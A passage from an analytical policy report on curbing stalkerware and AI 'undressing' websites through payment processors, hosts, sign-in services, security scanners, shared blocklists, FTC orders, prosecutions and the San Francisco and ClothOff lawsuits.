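PayPal payments to vDOS averaged $28,523 a month over the five months before August 2015. That month they fell by $12,458, while Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, replacing about half the loss. In September vDOS found other card processors and received $18,167 through them, but they too seem to have closed its accounts. By June 2016 card income had fallen to $1,700 a month.

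Total income peaked at over $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month on record. Attacks fell by about 40 percent, from nearly 100,000 a month to nearly 60,000, although those records were incomplete.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *r*, here the fraction of PayPal income that vDOS recovered by other means. Bitcoin payments rose 71 percent, so they must have averaged about $9,000 a month before that. PayPal therefore supplied about 76 percent of an average monthly income of $37,500, which makes *s* 0.76. Income later fell to about $20,000, a loss of 47 percent. Since the loss equals *s*(1 − *r*), *r* was about 0.4.

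Probably fewer than 40 percent of the PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, because some of the Bitcoin income will have come from new customers. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy used the same database to follow individual users and found that those who had paid through PayPal or similar services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. According to KrebsOnSecurity, most never came back. Some may have gone to other booters, but PayPal was closing their accounts too.

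An undressing site that lost card and PayPal payments would probably keep more of its customers than vDOS did. In 2015 customers usually had to buy Bitcoin elsewhere before paying with it, but a modern checkout page can buy it for them. Suppose an undressing site receives 70 percent of its income through cards and PayPal. If it kept 40 percent of that income after losing both, as vDOS did (*r* = 0.4), its total income would fall by 42 percent. If an easier checkout raised *r* to 0.8, its income would fall by only 14 percent. A site that already takes only cryptocurrency directly from its customers would lose nothing.

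So payment companies would achieve much more if they also closed the route from cards to cryptocurrency. Customers would then have to open an account with a cryptocurrency exchange, often with identity documents, and learn to send the money themselves. Someone who wants a single image for a dollar or less may well not bother.

### Hosting and delivery

Lakatos found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services for 62 of 85 undressing sites. A host supplies the computers a website runs on. A delivery service sits between the host and visitors, sends out copies of the pages and absorbs attacks. It also hides the host's address, so someone who wants to complain may be able to find Cloudflare but not the host.

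The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had similar findings in its larger sample. Cloudflare served 104 of 181 sites, and Vercel, a company that hosts and delivers websites, served another 28, for a combined share of about three quarters. The Institute saw no sign that the infrastructure companies in its sample knew of their part in the trade, but Lakatos had published his findings about Amazon and Cloudflare a year earlier.

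Many sellers depend on these companies, which meets the first condition for a chokepoint, but the companies are easy to replace. Most of the sites use common web software that an operator can quickly set up again with another company. If Cloudflare alone acted, many sites would probably be back within days. If the main companies shared a list and refused the same sites, operators would have to use less reliable hosts, which may charge more and protect them less well from attacks.

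An undressing site may be harder to move than an ordinary website because it also needs powerful computers to run its image model. Companies that rent out such computers may therefore be a better chokepoint than Cloudflare, but there seems to be no public list of the ones undressing sites use. The Institute examined domain records, security certificates and web pages, which show who delivers a site but not who runs its model. The model could be on a different company's computers or belong to a supplier that serves several sites.

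The history of stalkerware offers little evidence that hosts will act on their own. The German host Hetzner had been hosting the data that the stalkerware app Spyhide collected. When a security flaw exposed the app, Hetzner said that it did not permit spyware, according to TechPlugged's *Massive Stalkerware Exposes Tens of Thousands of Android Devices to Privacy Breach*. Cocospy's storage at Amazon disappeared, but that doesn't show whether Amazon acted on its own.

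Cloudflare's record with booters was no better. *Stress Testing the Booters* reports tests of attacks from 15 booters, all of which used Cloudflare's protection. The researchers complained to Cloudflare in June 2014 and had received no reply when they wrote the paper the following year. Cloudflare may handle such complaints differently today.

A host that acts against a stalkerware seller should take the same care over victims' safety as an app store should. It should also preserve the data for investigators, because victims may need the records as evidence. An undressing site's server may also hold evidence, including the photos customers uploaded.

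### Sign-in services

Google's sign-in service was available on 53 of the 85 sites that Lakatos reviewed and on 12 of the 20 that Gibson and colleagues examined. Of those 20, four accepted sign-ins through the chat service Discord, three through Apple and one through Twitter.

To offer Google's sign-in, an operator registers its website with Google and receives an identifying code. When a customer clicks the sign-in button, Google confirms who they are, and the site opens an account for them without making them create a password. Google can cancel the registration at any time, which disables the button.

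Losing a sign-in service would annoy customers more than it would stop them. Sites can let people register with an email address, and four of the 20 let customers start making images without an account. The loss might be larger among existing customers with unspent credits until the operator gave them another way to sign in. Even so, *r* is probably close to 1.

The registrations may be more useful to Google for finding undressing sites. Its search staff could compare them with the sites in its results, and its advertising staff could compare them with the pages that advertisers link to. The Institute also found Google Tag Manager, a free tool for managing the code that tracks visitors, on 93 of the 181 sites it examined. Google therefore already has records connected with many of the sites that it has been slow to remove from search.

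### One supplier behind many sites

Five of the sites that Gibson and colleagues sampled rented out their image models, and each could supply many other sites. A reseller's website takes the customer's photo and money, sends the photo to the supplier, and passes on the finished image. The customer may never learn that a second company was involved.

Access cost between $20 and $299, averaging $92. The most expensive offer, at $299 a month, included an account manager and a marketing plan, and invited the buyer to resell the service. A reseller charging each customer $16 a month would need 19 customers to cover that fee. Another supplier offered to put the reseller's watermark on the images.

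Stalkerware sellers have used a similar arrangement. 1Byte was behind a network of nine apps, including TheTruthSpy, that were practically identical but had different names. EFF publicised a security flaw that the apps shared.

A supplier with many resellers is a better target than any one of their websites. If 20 sites rent the same model, closing the supplier interrupts all 20. A payment company that drops a reseller should try to find out where it gets its images. Investigators could also look for watermarks or similar errors in images from different sites to identify a shared supplier. Nobody seems to have counted how many undressing sites depend on a supplier, so it is unclear how much of the trade targeting suppliers would affect.

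Open models limit the effect of cutting off a supplier. A reseller that loses its supplier can rent another site's model or install a freely available one on its own server. Running its own takes more skill, which many resellers may lack, since they rent models to avoid the technical work. But one person with that skill can set up a new supplier for the rest.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that developers of high-risk models could control access to them and try to trace how others use them. This might help with future models, but developers can't recall the copies of Stable Diffusion and Flux that people have already downloaded, or the thousands of modified versions people have made. The Institute cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate real people.

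### Protecting lawful sexual businesses

Payment companies have often treated lawful sexual businesses as a risk, and pressure to drop undressing sites could make this worse. It is easier for a bank to refuse all sexual content than to work out whether the people in each image consented.

In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site that many sex workers depend on, announced that it would prohibit sexually explicit content from October. Its chief executive, Tim Stokely, told the *Financial Times* that its banks had left it no choice. Six days after the announcement, the company dropped the plan and said it had received the assurances it needed. Until then, many people expected to lose their main income because of a decision they could not appeal.

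The lawful market for AI undressing is probably small, but a hurried reviewer could mistake other businesses for undressing tools, such as adult performers who edit their own pictures and generators that make sexual images of fictional people. A payment company that searches only for words such as "nude" and "AI" would find these businesses too.

Under a better rule, payment companies would refuse to process payments for services that make sexual images from photos of real people without checking consent. Gibson and colleagues suggest that a lawful service could borrow its checks from the sex industry. It could ask for identity documents to prove that the person shown is an adult, compare that person's face with the uploaded photo, and have staff review each upload. However, the service would then hold identity documents and intimate images that hackers might steal.

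Payment companies could find abusive sites by looking at how the sites describe themselves, which search terms and advertisements they use, and how often people report images made with them. An advertisement that offers to undress a classmate is good evidence by itself. A test with an AI-generated photo of a fictional person can then confirm what the site does.

Payment companies should tell a business which rule it has broken and let it appeal to a person who can restore the account. When a site clearly sells nonconsensual images, the company can freeze the account before hearing an appeal. In doubtful cases, it should give the business time to add consent checks before cutting off payments. A lawful business could then fix the problem, while an operator that depends on nonconsensual images would have little basis for an appeal.

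## Detection by security software

Security software can help the victim directly by finding stalkerware on her phone and telling her about it, whereas payment companies, hosts and app stores act against the seller. Detection works even if the seller is in a country where no regulator will act.

### How a scanner recognises stalkerware

A scanner compares the apps on a phone with what its maker knows about stalkerware. The simplest method is to calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and look for it in a list of hashes from known stalkerware. A match is almost certainly correct. But even a small change to the file produces a different hash, so the list may not cover the next version of the same app. Scanners therefore also check other features, such as the servers an app contacts and the permissions it has.

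An app that hides its icon, reads messages and uploads them to a website is suspicious whatever it is called. But some parental monitors do the same, so a scanner that detects apps by their behaviour also needs a rule for what counts as stalkerware.

Some tools, such as TinyCheck, work from outside the phone. TinyCheck monitors the phone's network traffic for connections to servers that researchers have linked to spying apps. In *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025) checked 20 parental-control apps from outside Google Play against TinyCheck's indicators, and eight matched as stalkerware. Google's built-in scanner, Play Protect, missed three of those eight. The indicators also matched four apps that were then on Google Play, including Life360, which many families use openly to share their locations. A list broad enough to catch disguised stalkerware may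 therefore also include apps that many people would defend.

### Why companies ignored it or gave it a mild label

Kaspersky said in 2019 that security companies were cautious because stalkerware was legal in some countries and they could not lawfully mark legally sold software as malicious. Most companies therefore used a label such as "not-a-virus", which a frightened user could easily read as reassurance. Galperin told CyberScoop that the industry had a history of "mostly ignoring this threat".

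Companies also disagreed about which apps to flag. Malwarebytes spent a month analysing more than 2,500 suspicious programs, and said its list then included 100 apps that no other company detected. Malwarebytes had a product to sell, but the laboratory AV-TEST saw the same problem. Its *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021) points out that no official body decides what stalkerware is, so one company may flag an app that another leaves alone.

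Dedicated anti-spyware apps did worse. According to Vijay and colleagues, the 2018 study by Chatterjee and colleagues found that these apps detected fewer than 7 percent of samples.

### Shared criteria and a shared list

In April 2019, Kaspersky replaced its mild label for stalkerware with a plain warning, called a privacy alert. The Coalition Against Stalkerware then gave all companies a common basis for such warnings. Its *Information for tech companies* recommends flagging apps that advertise covert spying, and apps that can track people or collect their sensitive data without their continuous consent or knowledge. It also covers apps that make secret monitoring easier, for example by hiding themselves or being difficult to uninstall.

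Google's definition of stalkerware on Android is stricter in one respect. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) explains that Google allows surveillance apps only for parents monitoring children and for companies managing devices. An app for tracking a spouse counts as stalkerware even if the spouse agrees and the app shows a permanent notice. Google therefore doesn't have to judge whether a partner consented freely, but the rule also excludes some monitoring that couples have freely agreed to.

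The Coalition Against Stalkerware (2020) also set out a plan, in a leaflet for its partners, for security companies, other technology firms and academics to exchange samples. The result was the Stalkerware Threat List, a collection of files that partner organisations have identified as stalkerware. A company that finds a new app can add it, and the others can update their scanners without finding it themselves.

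By November 2021, Gibson and colleagues had copied 6,439 Android samples from the list for their study of how sellers make money. *Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports that the list had 8,428 by December 2022, an increase of about 150 a month. Many of the additions were new versions of old products, so the increase is a poor measure of the number of sellers, but it does show how much work it takes to keep a scanner current.

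Jadhav and colleagues used the list to study whether newer versions of Android had weakened stalkerware. They found plenty of evidence that developers had responded to Android's changes, but little evidence that the apps had lost functions. Nobody seems to have measured how much the list improved detection.

### What the laboratory tests found

AV-Comparatives, working with EFF, tested ten Android security apps against 20 stalkerware apps in November 2019 and repeated the test in May 2020. Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Antiviruses Detect Stalkerware More Effectively Than Before* reports that nine of the ten products improved. SoS-VO's *Stalkerware Detection Rates Are Improving Across Antivirus Products*, a summary on a cybersecurity research site, reports that in separate tests on Windows, no product found more than 70 percent of the stalkerware in November, but by May all ten found at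 least 70 percent and four found all of it.

In 2021, AV-TEST published results for 18 products, and AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on Security* described a test of ten. The most recent test, by AV-Comparatives and EFF, took place in September 2025.

| Test | Security products | Stalkerware apps | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, November 2019 | 10 | 20 | 30% to 95% |
| AV-Comparatives, May 2020 | 10 | 20 | 75% to 95% for nine products |
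| AV-TEST, published July 2021 | 18 | 29 | 31% to 100% |
| AV-Comparatives, 2021 | 10 | 20 | 50% to 100% |
| AV-Comparatives, September 2025 | 13 | 17 | 53% to 100% |

Detection improved a lot between the first two rounds, which were only six months apart. But the second round seems to have used the same 20 apps, so some companies may have learned to recognise those apps without getting much better at finding others. The Coalition also published its definition around the time of the first round, so the tests can't be credited with all of the improvement.

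In 2025 Malwarebytes found all 17 apps, and four other products found 16. Together, the 13 products made 184 of 221 possible detections, or 83 percent. Small differences between products mean little, because a single app changes a product's detection rate by about six percentage points.

More worryingly, some products scored much lower in 2025 than in 2021. EFF (2025) notes that G Data was the only product to find every app in AV-Comparatives' 2021 test, but in 2025 it found 11 of 17. Trend Micro found all 29 apps in AV-TEST's 2021 test and only 10 of 17 in 2025. The laboratories chose different apps, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a buyer who chose either product for its 2021 score would have had poor protection four years later.

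AV-Comparatives designed the 2025 test to make such gaps hard to hide. It scanned each phone up to three times, with increasingly sensitive settings, and counted a detection only if the product showed the user a clear warning. The more sensitive scans detected nothing more. AV-Comparatives did not tell the security companies when it would test or which apps it would use. Its report does not name the stalkerware apps, partly so that an abuser can't look up which scanner misses a particular app.

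Play Protect, the only scanner on many Android phones, scored lowest, at 53 percent. It had also come last in AV-TEST's 2021 test, with 31 percent. EFF attributes the poor result to Play Protect's popularity, since some sellers tell buyers how to turn it off.

Suppose 100 victims have stalkerware on their phones, and 20 of them also have a security app that detects 90 percent of it. The other 80 have only Play Protect. If Play Protect detects 53 percent, about 60 victims will get a warning. If abusers have turned Play Protect off on half of the 80 phones, only about 39 will. Improving Play Protect and making it harder to disable would therefore probably help more people than raising the best paid products' detection rates by a few points.

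### The Cambridge study

Laboratories usually test the latest version of each app. Vijay and colleagues at the University of Cambridge also studied older ones. They examined 82 versions of four brands, of which 75 were official releases and seven had been modified by other people. They read the apps' code and ran the apps on two phones. They bought no subscriptions, to avoid funding the sellers, so they could examine paid features only in the code.

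The researchers who found that Google's rules mostly displaced the abuse also submitted the apps' official releases to VirusTotal, which runs files through scanners from many companies. An average of 32 out of 66 scanners flagged each version of TheTruthSpy, but only two flagged a typical version of a child-safety app on Google Play from the company behind mSpy. No scanner flagged the Google Play versions of Cerberus, an anti-theft app.

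Some of this gap is reasonable, because the Google Play versions had fewer invasive functions. The result for TheTruthSpy is harder to excuse, because its seller openly marketed it for spying on partners. But VirusTotal includes scanners that nobody would buy for a phone, so the figure probably understates how well a good phone app protects users.

Vijay and colleagues recommend that scanners give more weight to what an app does than to its name or file. They also found no servers shared across the four brands, so a general list of stalkerware servers will miss any brand that nobody has specifically investigated.

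### When a warning puts the victim in danger

An abuser can tell that someone has removed stalkerware because the data stops arriving. Kaspersky wrote that the consequences could range from a worse argument to physical violence, and that non-profits had seen such cases. Removal may not end the surveillance. Jadhav and colleagues point out that an abuser can take the phone and reinstall the app, or force the victim to reinstall it.

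A warning can also expose the victim, because stalkerware may send the abuser screenshots or copies of notifications showing that she has seen it. If the scanner flags the app during installation, the warning reaches him instead of her because he is holding the phone.

The Coalition Against Stalkerware advises companies not to let anyone add stalkerware to a scanner's list of trusted apps. It wants them to report a new installation through a separate channel, such as email. If a scanner finds the app later, it should explain clearly what kind of threat the app is and let the user decide whether to remove it. However, an abuser who knows the victim's passcode may also read her email.

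By the 2025 test, the industry had become much better at finding stalkerware than at telling people about it. No product removed stalkerware automatically, but most recommended immediate removal without mentioning that this could be dangerous. Only Kaspersky's app gave that warning. Most products used vague labels such as "Threat detected", and none used a separate channel to alert users.

AV-Comparatives advises victims to contact a helpline before uninstalling anything, and to use another device for the first steps, such as changing passwords. Victims who may want to go to the police should keep evidence of the app. A victim who knows about the app can plan around it without removing it, for example by calling a lawyer from a friend's phone.

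Vijay and colleagues suggest that Android itself repeatedly show an alert that nobody can dismiss when an app behaves suspiciously, for example by hiding its icon while reading the phone's location. The alert would reach people who have no security app, but an abuser who checks the phone would see it too.

### Substitutes for scanning the victim's phone

This kind of detection doesn't help a woman whose photo someone has uploaded to an undressing site, because the site puts nothing on her phone. Any protection has to operate on the customer's device or a company's service, where she usually has no control over it.

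#### Blocking known sites

A browser, a school network or a parental-control app can block undressing sites by checking each address a user requests against a list. The browser company, the school or the parent decides whether to do this. A girl whose classmate wants to use an AI tool to make a fake nude of her has no say in that decision, and her protection may depend on whether his parents have turned on a filter.

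A school can filter its own network and laptops, and parents can filter their home broadband, but neither filter covers a phone that uses mobile data. The fraction of customers who find another way, *r*, is probably close to 1 for teenagers with their own unrestricted phones. It should be much lower for younger children whose only device has parental controls.

Browsers could reach far more people, since the main ones already warn users about fraudulent sites. Those warnings work because people don't want to be defrauded, but a man trying to make a fake nude of a colleague knows what the site does and would ignore a warning if he could. Blocking the site outright would stop him in that browser, though it would be a bigger step for a browser company than warning people about fraud.

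There seems to be no published test of how many undressing sites these filters block. When Internet Matters ran its searches in November 2025 with the broadband provider's parental controls on, undressing sites still filled most of the first page of results for some phrases. The controls may still have blocked those sites, because a filter can let a search result appear and block the site behind it. A researcher could easily try to open the same list of known sites through each major filter and publish the results.

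Blocking works much better against dedicated undressing sites than against general-purpose AI tools. A school that wanted to stop pupils from using a chatbot to undress people in photos would have to block the whole chatbot or rely on the company's safeguards.

#### Flagging apps on the customer's phone

According to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion*, Google's Android security team disables stalkerware already installed on phones and warns the people who installed it. Google could do the same with dedicated undressing apps, and security companies could add them to their scanners.

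But the customer wants the app, so he may ignore the warning or remove the scanner. Flagging is more promising on a child's phone, if the alert goes to a parent who can delete the app. The person in the photo again has no say. The alert is unlikely to endanger her as a stalkerware warning might, though, because it doesn't suggest to the customer that she has discovered anything.

No test seems to show whether phone scanners detect undressing apps. Play Protect's results with stalkerware give little reason to expect high detection rates, and some undressing apps would be harder to recognise than stalkerware. One of the disguised apps that AI Forensics found loaded its sexual functions from a website. A scanner examining that app would find only a hairstyle editor unless it had the website's address.

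#### Sharing web addresses between companies

Companies can share the web addresses of undressing sites with one another, as Meta does through Lantern. Each company that receives the list decides how to use it, and the people it is trying to protect need not know the list exists. Companies can therefore stop a site before anyone uploads a particular woman's photo, but she can't check whether any of them has acted.

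So far, Meta has reported how many addresses it shared but not how many sites other companies then blocked. The 3,800 addresses it shared in about three months far outnumber the 181 websites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted. Some of the addresses will be different pages on one site, and others may be domains that operators have already abandoned, so the length of the list is a poor measure of its value.

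A list of web addresses could still do more against undressing tools than the threat list did against stalkerware. Security companies use stalkerware samples mainly to improve scanners, but search engines, advertising platforms, payment companies and filters can all act against a website once they have its address. If they all acted in the same week, the site's operator would have to replace several services at once.

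#### Matching images after the fact

Image matching can detect the picture itself. SWGfL, the British charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, also runs StopNCII.org, a service for adults who fear that someone will share an intimate image of them. It calculates a fingerprint of the picture on the person's device and sends only the fingerprint to participating companies. If someone uploads a matching picture, the company can review and remove it.

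This is the only one of the four substitutes that the person in the picture can start on her own. She also decides which pictures to submit and never has to show them to a stranger.

Unlike the hash of an app, the fingerprint of a picture has to stay nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. Suppose the fingerprint consists of 256 ones and zeros, and a company treats two pictures as a match if their fingerprints differ in no more than 31 places. The fingerprint of a slightly smaller copy might differ from the original's in ten places, so the copy would match. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places.

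A victim needs a copy of the fake to make its fingerprint, and many victims only hear about the fake from someone else. Submitting the original clothed photo may not help, because the fake can differ too much to match. If companies accepted looser matches to catch the fake, they might also remove the innocent original. Even if one fake is fingerprinted, an undressing tool's customer who has made ten can share another that doesn't match that fingerprint.

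Matching also can't find a picture that stays on the customer's phone, or one that he shares on a service outside the scheme. Companies can't count the copies they miss, so the number of matches doesn't show how much matching reduces the spread of the images. Matching is worth having because it can spare a victim from reporting the same picture repeatedly, but it doesn't stop the undressing tool from making another.

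### What carries over

Scanning doesn't transfer to undressing tools, but the way companies organised it largely does. The Coalition agreed on a definition of stalkerware without waiting for lawmakers. Companies could agree to act on any tool that offers to undress people, or that readily turns a clothed photo of a real person into a realistic nude without checking consent. This would help most with face-swap apps and general editors, where one company may now remove a product that another keeps. Some disagreement would remain, as it has among antivirus companies.

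A shared list could record each tool's websites, apps and known suppliers, with the evidence for including it. Researchers should have access, as they do to the threat list, and a company should be able to challenge its inclusion. But the list shouldn't be public, because buyers could use it to find the tools.

The tests may be the most useful part of the stalkerware crackdown to copy. The Tech Transparency Project, Digitalt Ansvar and Internet Matters have all tested how easily people can find undressing tools, but they used different methods, so it is hard to track a company's results over time. A regular test could use the same method on every search engine, app store and advertising platform. Like AV-Comparatives, the testers could run the tests unannounced, publish each company's score and keep the tools' names secret. They should also include some tools from earlier rounds to check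 that they haven't come back.

A bad score would probably hurt these companies less than it hurts an antivirus company. People buy antivirus software to detect threats, so a company that misses half the stalkerware may lose sales. Hardly anyone chooses a search engine for how well it hides undressing sites. The score would matter more if advertisers, investors or regulators paid attention to it.

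## Orders and prosecutions against the makers

Regulators and prosecutors can also act against the makers themselves. In the United States they have used three legal routes against stalkerware:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, brings civil cases over unfair or deceptive business practices. Its first two stalkerware cases ended in consent orders, which are settlements it can enforce later.
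- State attorneys general sue under their own states' consumer laws, which may let them collect a penalty straight away.
- Federal prosecutors charge makers with a crime. This is the only route that can lead to prison, but prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the maker knew.

### The case against SpyFone

Support King, whose chief executive was Scott Zuckerman, sold apps under the SpyFone brand that let a buyer read someone's messages, see their location and, in one version, record their calls. The FTC (2021) alleged that buyers had to bypass many of an Android phone's protections to install the app, and that the company told them how to hide it. The app appeared in the phone's settings as "System Service".

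The FTC alleged that Support King and Zuckerman sold products for secret monitoring without taking reasonable steps to ensure that customers used them lawfully. It also accused them of lying about security, because they promised reasonable precautions but stored photos and text messages unencrypted. After a hacker reached data on about 2,200 people in August 2018, they told customers they would work with security experts and the police, but did neither.

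The claim about lawful use is the most relevant to undressing tools, because it didn't depend on showing that Zuckerman wanted anyone to stalk a partner. It also seems to fit the 20 undressing sites that Gibson and colleagues examined, none of which tried to verify consent. But Zuckerman settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

The consent order, which became final in December 2021, was the FTC's first ban on a stalkerware business. It bars Support King and Zuckerman from selling or marketing any surveillance product or service. It also required them to delete the data they had collected illegally and tell phone owners that someone might have monitored them. The settlement included no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $43,280. If a court counted every sale as a violation, 100 sales could cost up to $4.3 million.

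Rohit Chopra, one of the five commissioners, said that stalkerware makers should also face criminal sanctions under the hacking and wiretap laws, the Mammoth Times reported.

### SpyTrac

A year after the ban, TechCrunch's *Support King, banned by FTC, linked to new stalkerware operation* described SpyTrac, an app that had compromised more than 1.3 million devices. A group of developers called Aztec Labs maintained it. Server logs showed three developers in Bosnia signing in with several sets of credentials, some with Support King email addresses. A file on the server held keys to cloud storage belonging to Support King and to GovAssist, an immigration-services business that Zuckerman also headed.

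Zuckerman denied that he or his businesses had any connection with SpyTrac or access to its servers. He said SpyTrac's technical lead had worked for Support King as a contractor until October 2021. A former FTC lawyer who reviewed the findings thought they pointed to a likely breach of the ban. The FTC declined to comment. SpyTrac and two near-identical apps went offline shortly after TechCrunch contacted Zuckerman.

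Some of the same developers worked on both SpyFone and SpyTrac, but the logs don't show who owned SpyTrac or received its income. Techdirt's *Stalkerware Banned By The FTC Is Still Doing Plenty Of Stalking* went further than this evidence when it concluded that SpyFone had simply continued under a new name. SpyTrac turned away visitors from the United States, which suggests that its operators wanted to stay out of reach of US law. Turning them away would have prevented some sales to Americans while sales continued elsewhere.

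A rival called SpyPhone acquired SpyFone's domain name, so SpyFone customers who tried to log in reached the rival's website. A future order could prevent this by making the app's seller surrender its domains.

### What a ban on a named person adds

The FTC's order bans Zuckerman as well as Support King, so he cannot lawfully sell the same product through a new company. Its data-security requirements apply to any business he controls that collects personal information online, and an independent assessor has to check those businesses every two years.

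In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order or exempt his new ventures from its reporting, audit and compliance requirements. He argued that SpyFone no longer existed, that his current businesses were unrelated to it, and that compliance cost him more than $100,000 a year. The FTC refused in December 2025, reasoning that SpyFone's closure was an intended result of the order and so could not be a reason to lift it. It also rejected his argument about cost, because his businesses would have little to comply with if they collected no personal data, and the public would still need the order's protection if they did.

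The decision also shows how much supervision such an order needs. The FTC found that Zuckerman had failed to comply in three of the previous four years. In March 2023 its staff told him that his first assessor had accepted assurances about security without checking the evidence. The decision mentions neither a fine for these failures nor SpyTrac.

Supporters of the ban value it partly as a warning to other sellers. *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025), by the US privacy organisation EPIC, argues that weakening the ban would embolden them. NNEDV's *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* also praises the ban's deterrent effect, but adds that stalkerware has become more prevalent since 2021. If that is right, the ban can't have deterred many sellers, though security companies' conflicting counts make the increase hard to check.

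A personal ban is therefore most useful against someone whose name is known, who lives within the regulator's reach and who wants to run other businesses openly. It would have little effect on a seller like 1Byte, the Vietnamese company behind TheTruthSpy, which used forged American identities to collect payments. EFF urged the FTC to investigate 1Byte in 2022, but the FTC does not seem to have brought a case against it.

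### Other cases against stalkerware makers

| Case | Legal claim | Penalty | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina-X, FTC, 2020 | Unfair sale of monitoring apps; false claims about data security | No fine; limits on future sales | The company had already stopped selling it |
| SpyFone, FTC, 2021 | Unfair sale of monitoring apps; false claims about data security | No fine; a ban on the company and its chief executive | It closed |
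| PhoneSpector and Highster, New York, 2023 | Deceptive business practices | $410,000 | The apps had gone offline by February 2024 |
| pcTattletale, federal prosecutors, 2026 | Selling a product while knowing that its main use was secret interception | $5,000 fine and supervised release | It had already closed after a breach |

The order against Retina-X was weaker than the SpyFone ban. It let the company and its owner sell monitoring apps again if they took steps to ensure customers had a legitimate purpose, such as supervising a child. The weaker terms made little practical difference because Retina-X had shut down after several hacks.

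New York's attorney general accused the owner of PhoneSpector and Highster of misleading customers about whether it was legal to use the apps secretly. The settlement required the apps to notify the phone's owner. This condition may have hurt the business more than the penalty, because an app is much less appealing to an abuser if the phone's owner knows about it. The apps disappeared within about a year, but their owner may have had other reasons to shut them down.

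The criminal case was against Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale. His website warned customers not to break the law, but in a YouTube video he recommended the app for checking on a spouse and promised that "they won't be able to see it". CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reports that an undercover federal agent contacted him, posing as a customer and as a marketing affiliate. In his plea agreement, Fleming admitted advertising directly to people who wanted to spy on partners without their knowledge.

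Spyware maker Bryan Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. That April, a judge in San Diego fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to the one day he had already spent in custody, followed by supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for neither prison nor a fine, according to TechCrunch's *Convicted spyware maker Bryan Fleming avoids jail at sentencing* (2026). The previous conviction of a US stalkerware maker, in 2014 over an app called StealthGenie, brought a $500,000 fine and no prison time.

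The prosecution was also slow. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* dates Fleming's arrest to December 2022, but pcTattletale stayed in business for another 17 months, until the breach that closed it. The conviction may still discourage other makers, and Galperin told TechCrunch she hoped it would change "the risk calculus" for them. But many small businesses could pay Fleming's fine from a month's income.

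Such cases are rare. Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that Homeland Security Investigations, the agency that pursued Fleming, began investigating more than 100 stalkerware companies in June 2021. His is the only known conviction from that investigation. SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case* explains that investigators focused on him because he worked from inside the United States.

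Police elsewhere have also charged makers in their own countries. The Coalition Against Stalkerware (2022) reported that Australian police had charged a 24-year-old over Imminent Monitor, a program for secretly controlling someone else's computer, which many domestic abusers had used.

### San Francisco's suit

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024. City officials called the case the first of its kind. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024), Chiu relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. He also used California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets government lawyers sue a business for breaking other laws.

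Chiu's office did not yet know who owned many of the sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) named five companies and one person, and left room for up to 50 defendants whose names the city would add later. In March 2025, an amended complaint added one company, four people and more websites.

The first settlement came in May 2025, with Briver, a New Mexico company that the city accused of running two of the sites. Briver agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty and accepted a permanent injunction that bars the company and its owners from operating any site that makes nonconsensual fake pornography. The penalty was small for this trade, since another site claims to have paid its promoters 26 times as much in commission.

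Another defendant, Richard Tang, at first refused to close his tool. Particle News' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reports that he claimed free-speech protection and invoked Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. The Section 230 defence looks weak for an undressing site, since the operator's own software makes the image. But Tang later settled too, so the court did not rule on either defence.

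*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports, citing Chiu, that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit, including the two that had settled. The city expected default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three others: Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. It was still trying to serve one more defendant. No final judgment against these defendants seems to have been announced since.

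Eleven of the sites that Chiu first sued over had closed, "at least in California". The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) counts sites that Californians could no longer reach together with sites that had gone offline, and a site that blocks only California can keep most of its customers. The count had risen by only one since June 2025.

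The suit had no visible effect on the trade as a whole. Traffic to ten leading undressing sites rose slightly during the months when the city announced its first ten closures, though some of that traffic could have come from customers of the closed sites.

### The suit against ClothOff

In October 2025 a 17-year-old girl from New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, an undressing tool. She alleges that a classmate used it on an Instagram photo of her at the beach, taken when she was 14. Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images* reports that the fake then spread through group chats and social media. She wants the court to make the operators delete all their images and close the tool.

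She had first sued the tool's users. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that people accused under child pornography laws tend to invoke their constitutional right to remain silent, which makes it very hard to learn what happened. Punishing users also leaves the tool available. A Spanish court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates, but Fortune (2024) found that the tool they had used was still easy to access.

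The defendants are a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed and run the tool. Vogt thinks existing law covers them, including product liability, which holds companies liable for harm caused by defective or dangerous products. ClothOff replied that it blocks attempts to make images of minors or people who haven't consented, and that it is "technically impossible" to make child sexual abuse material with it. The girl's account, if proven, would show that this is false.

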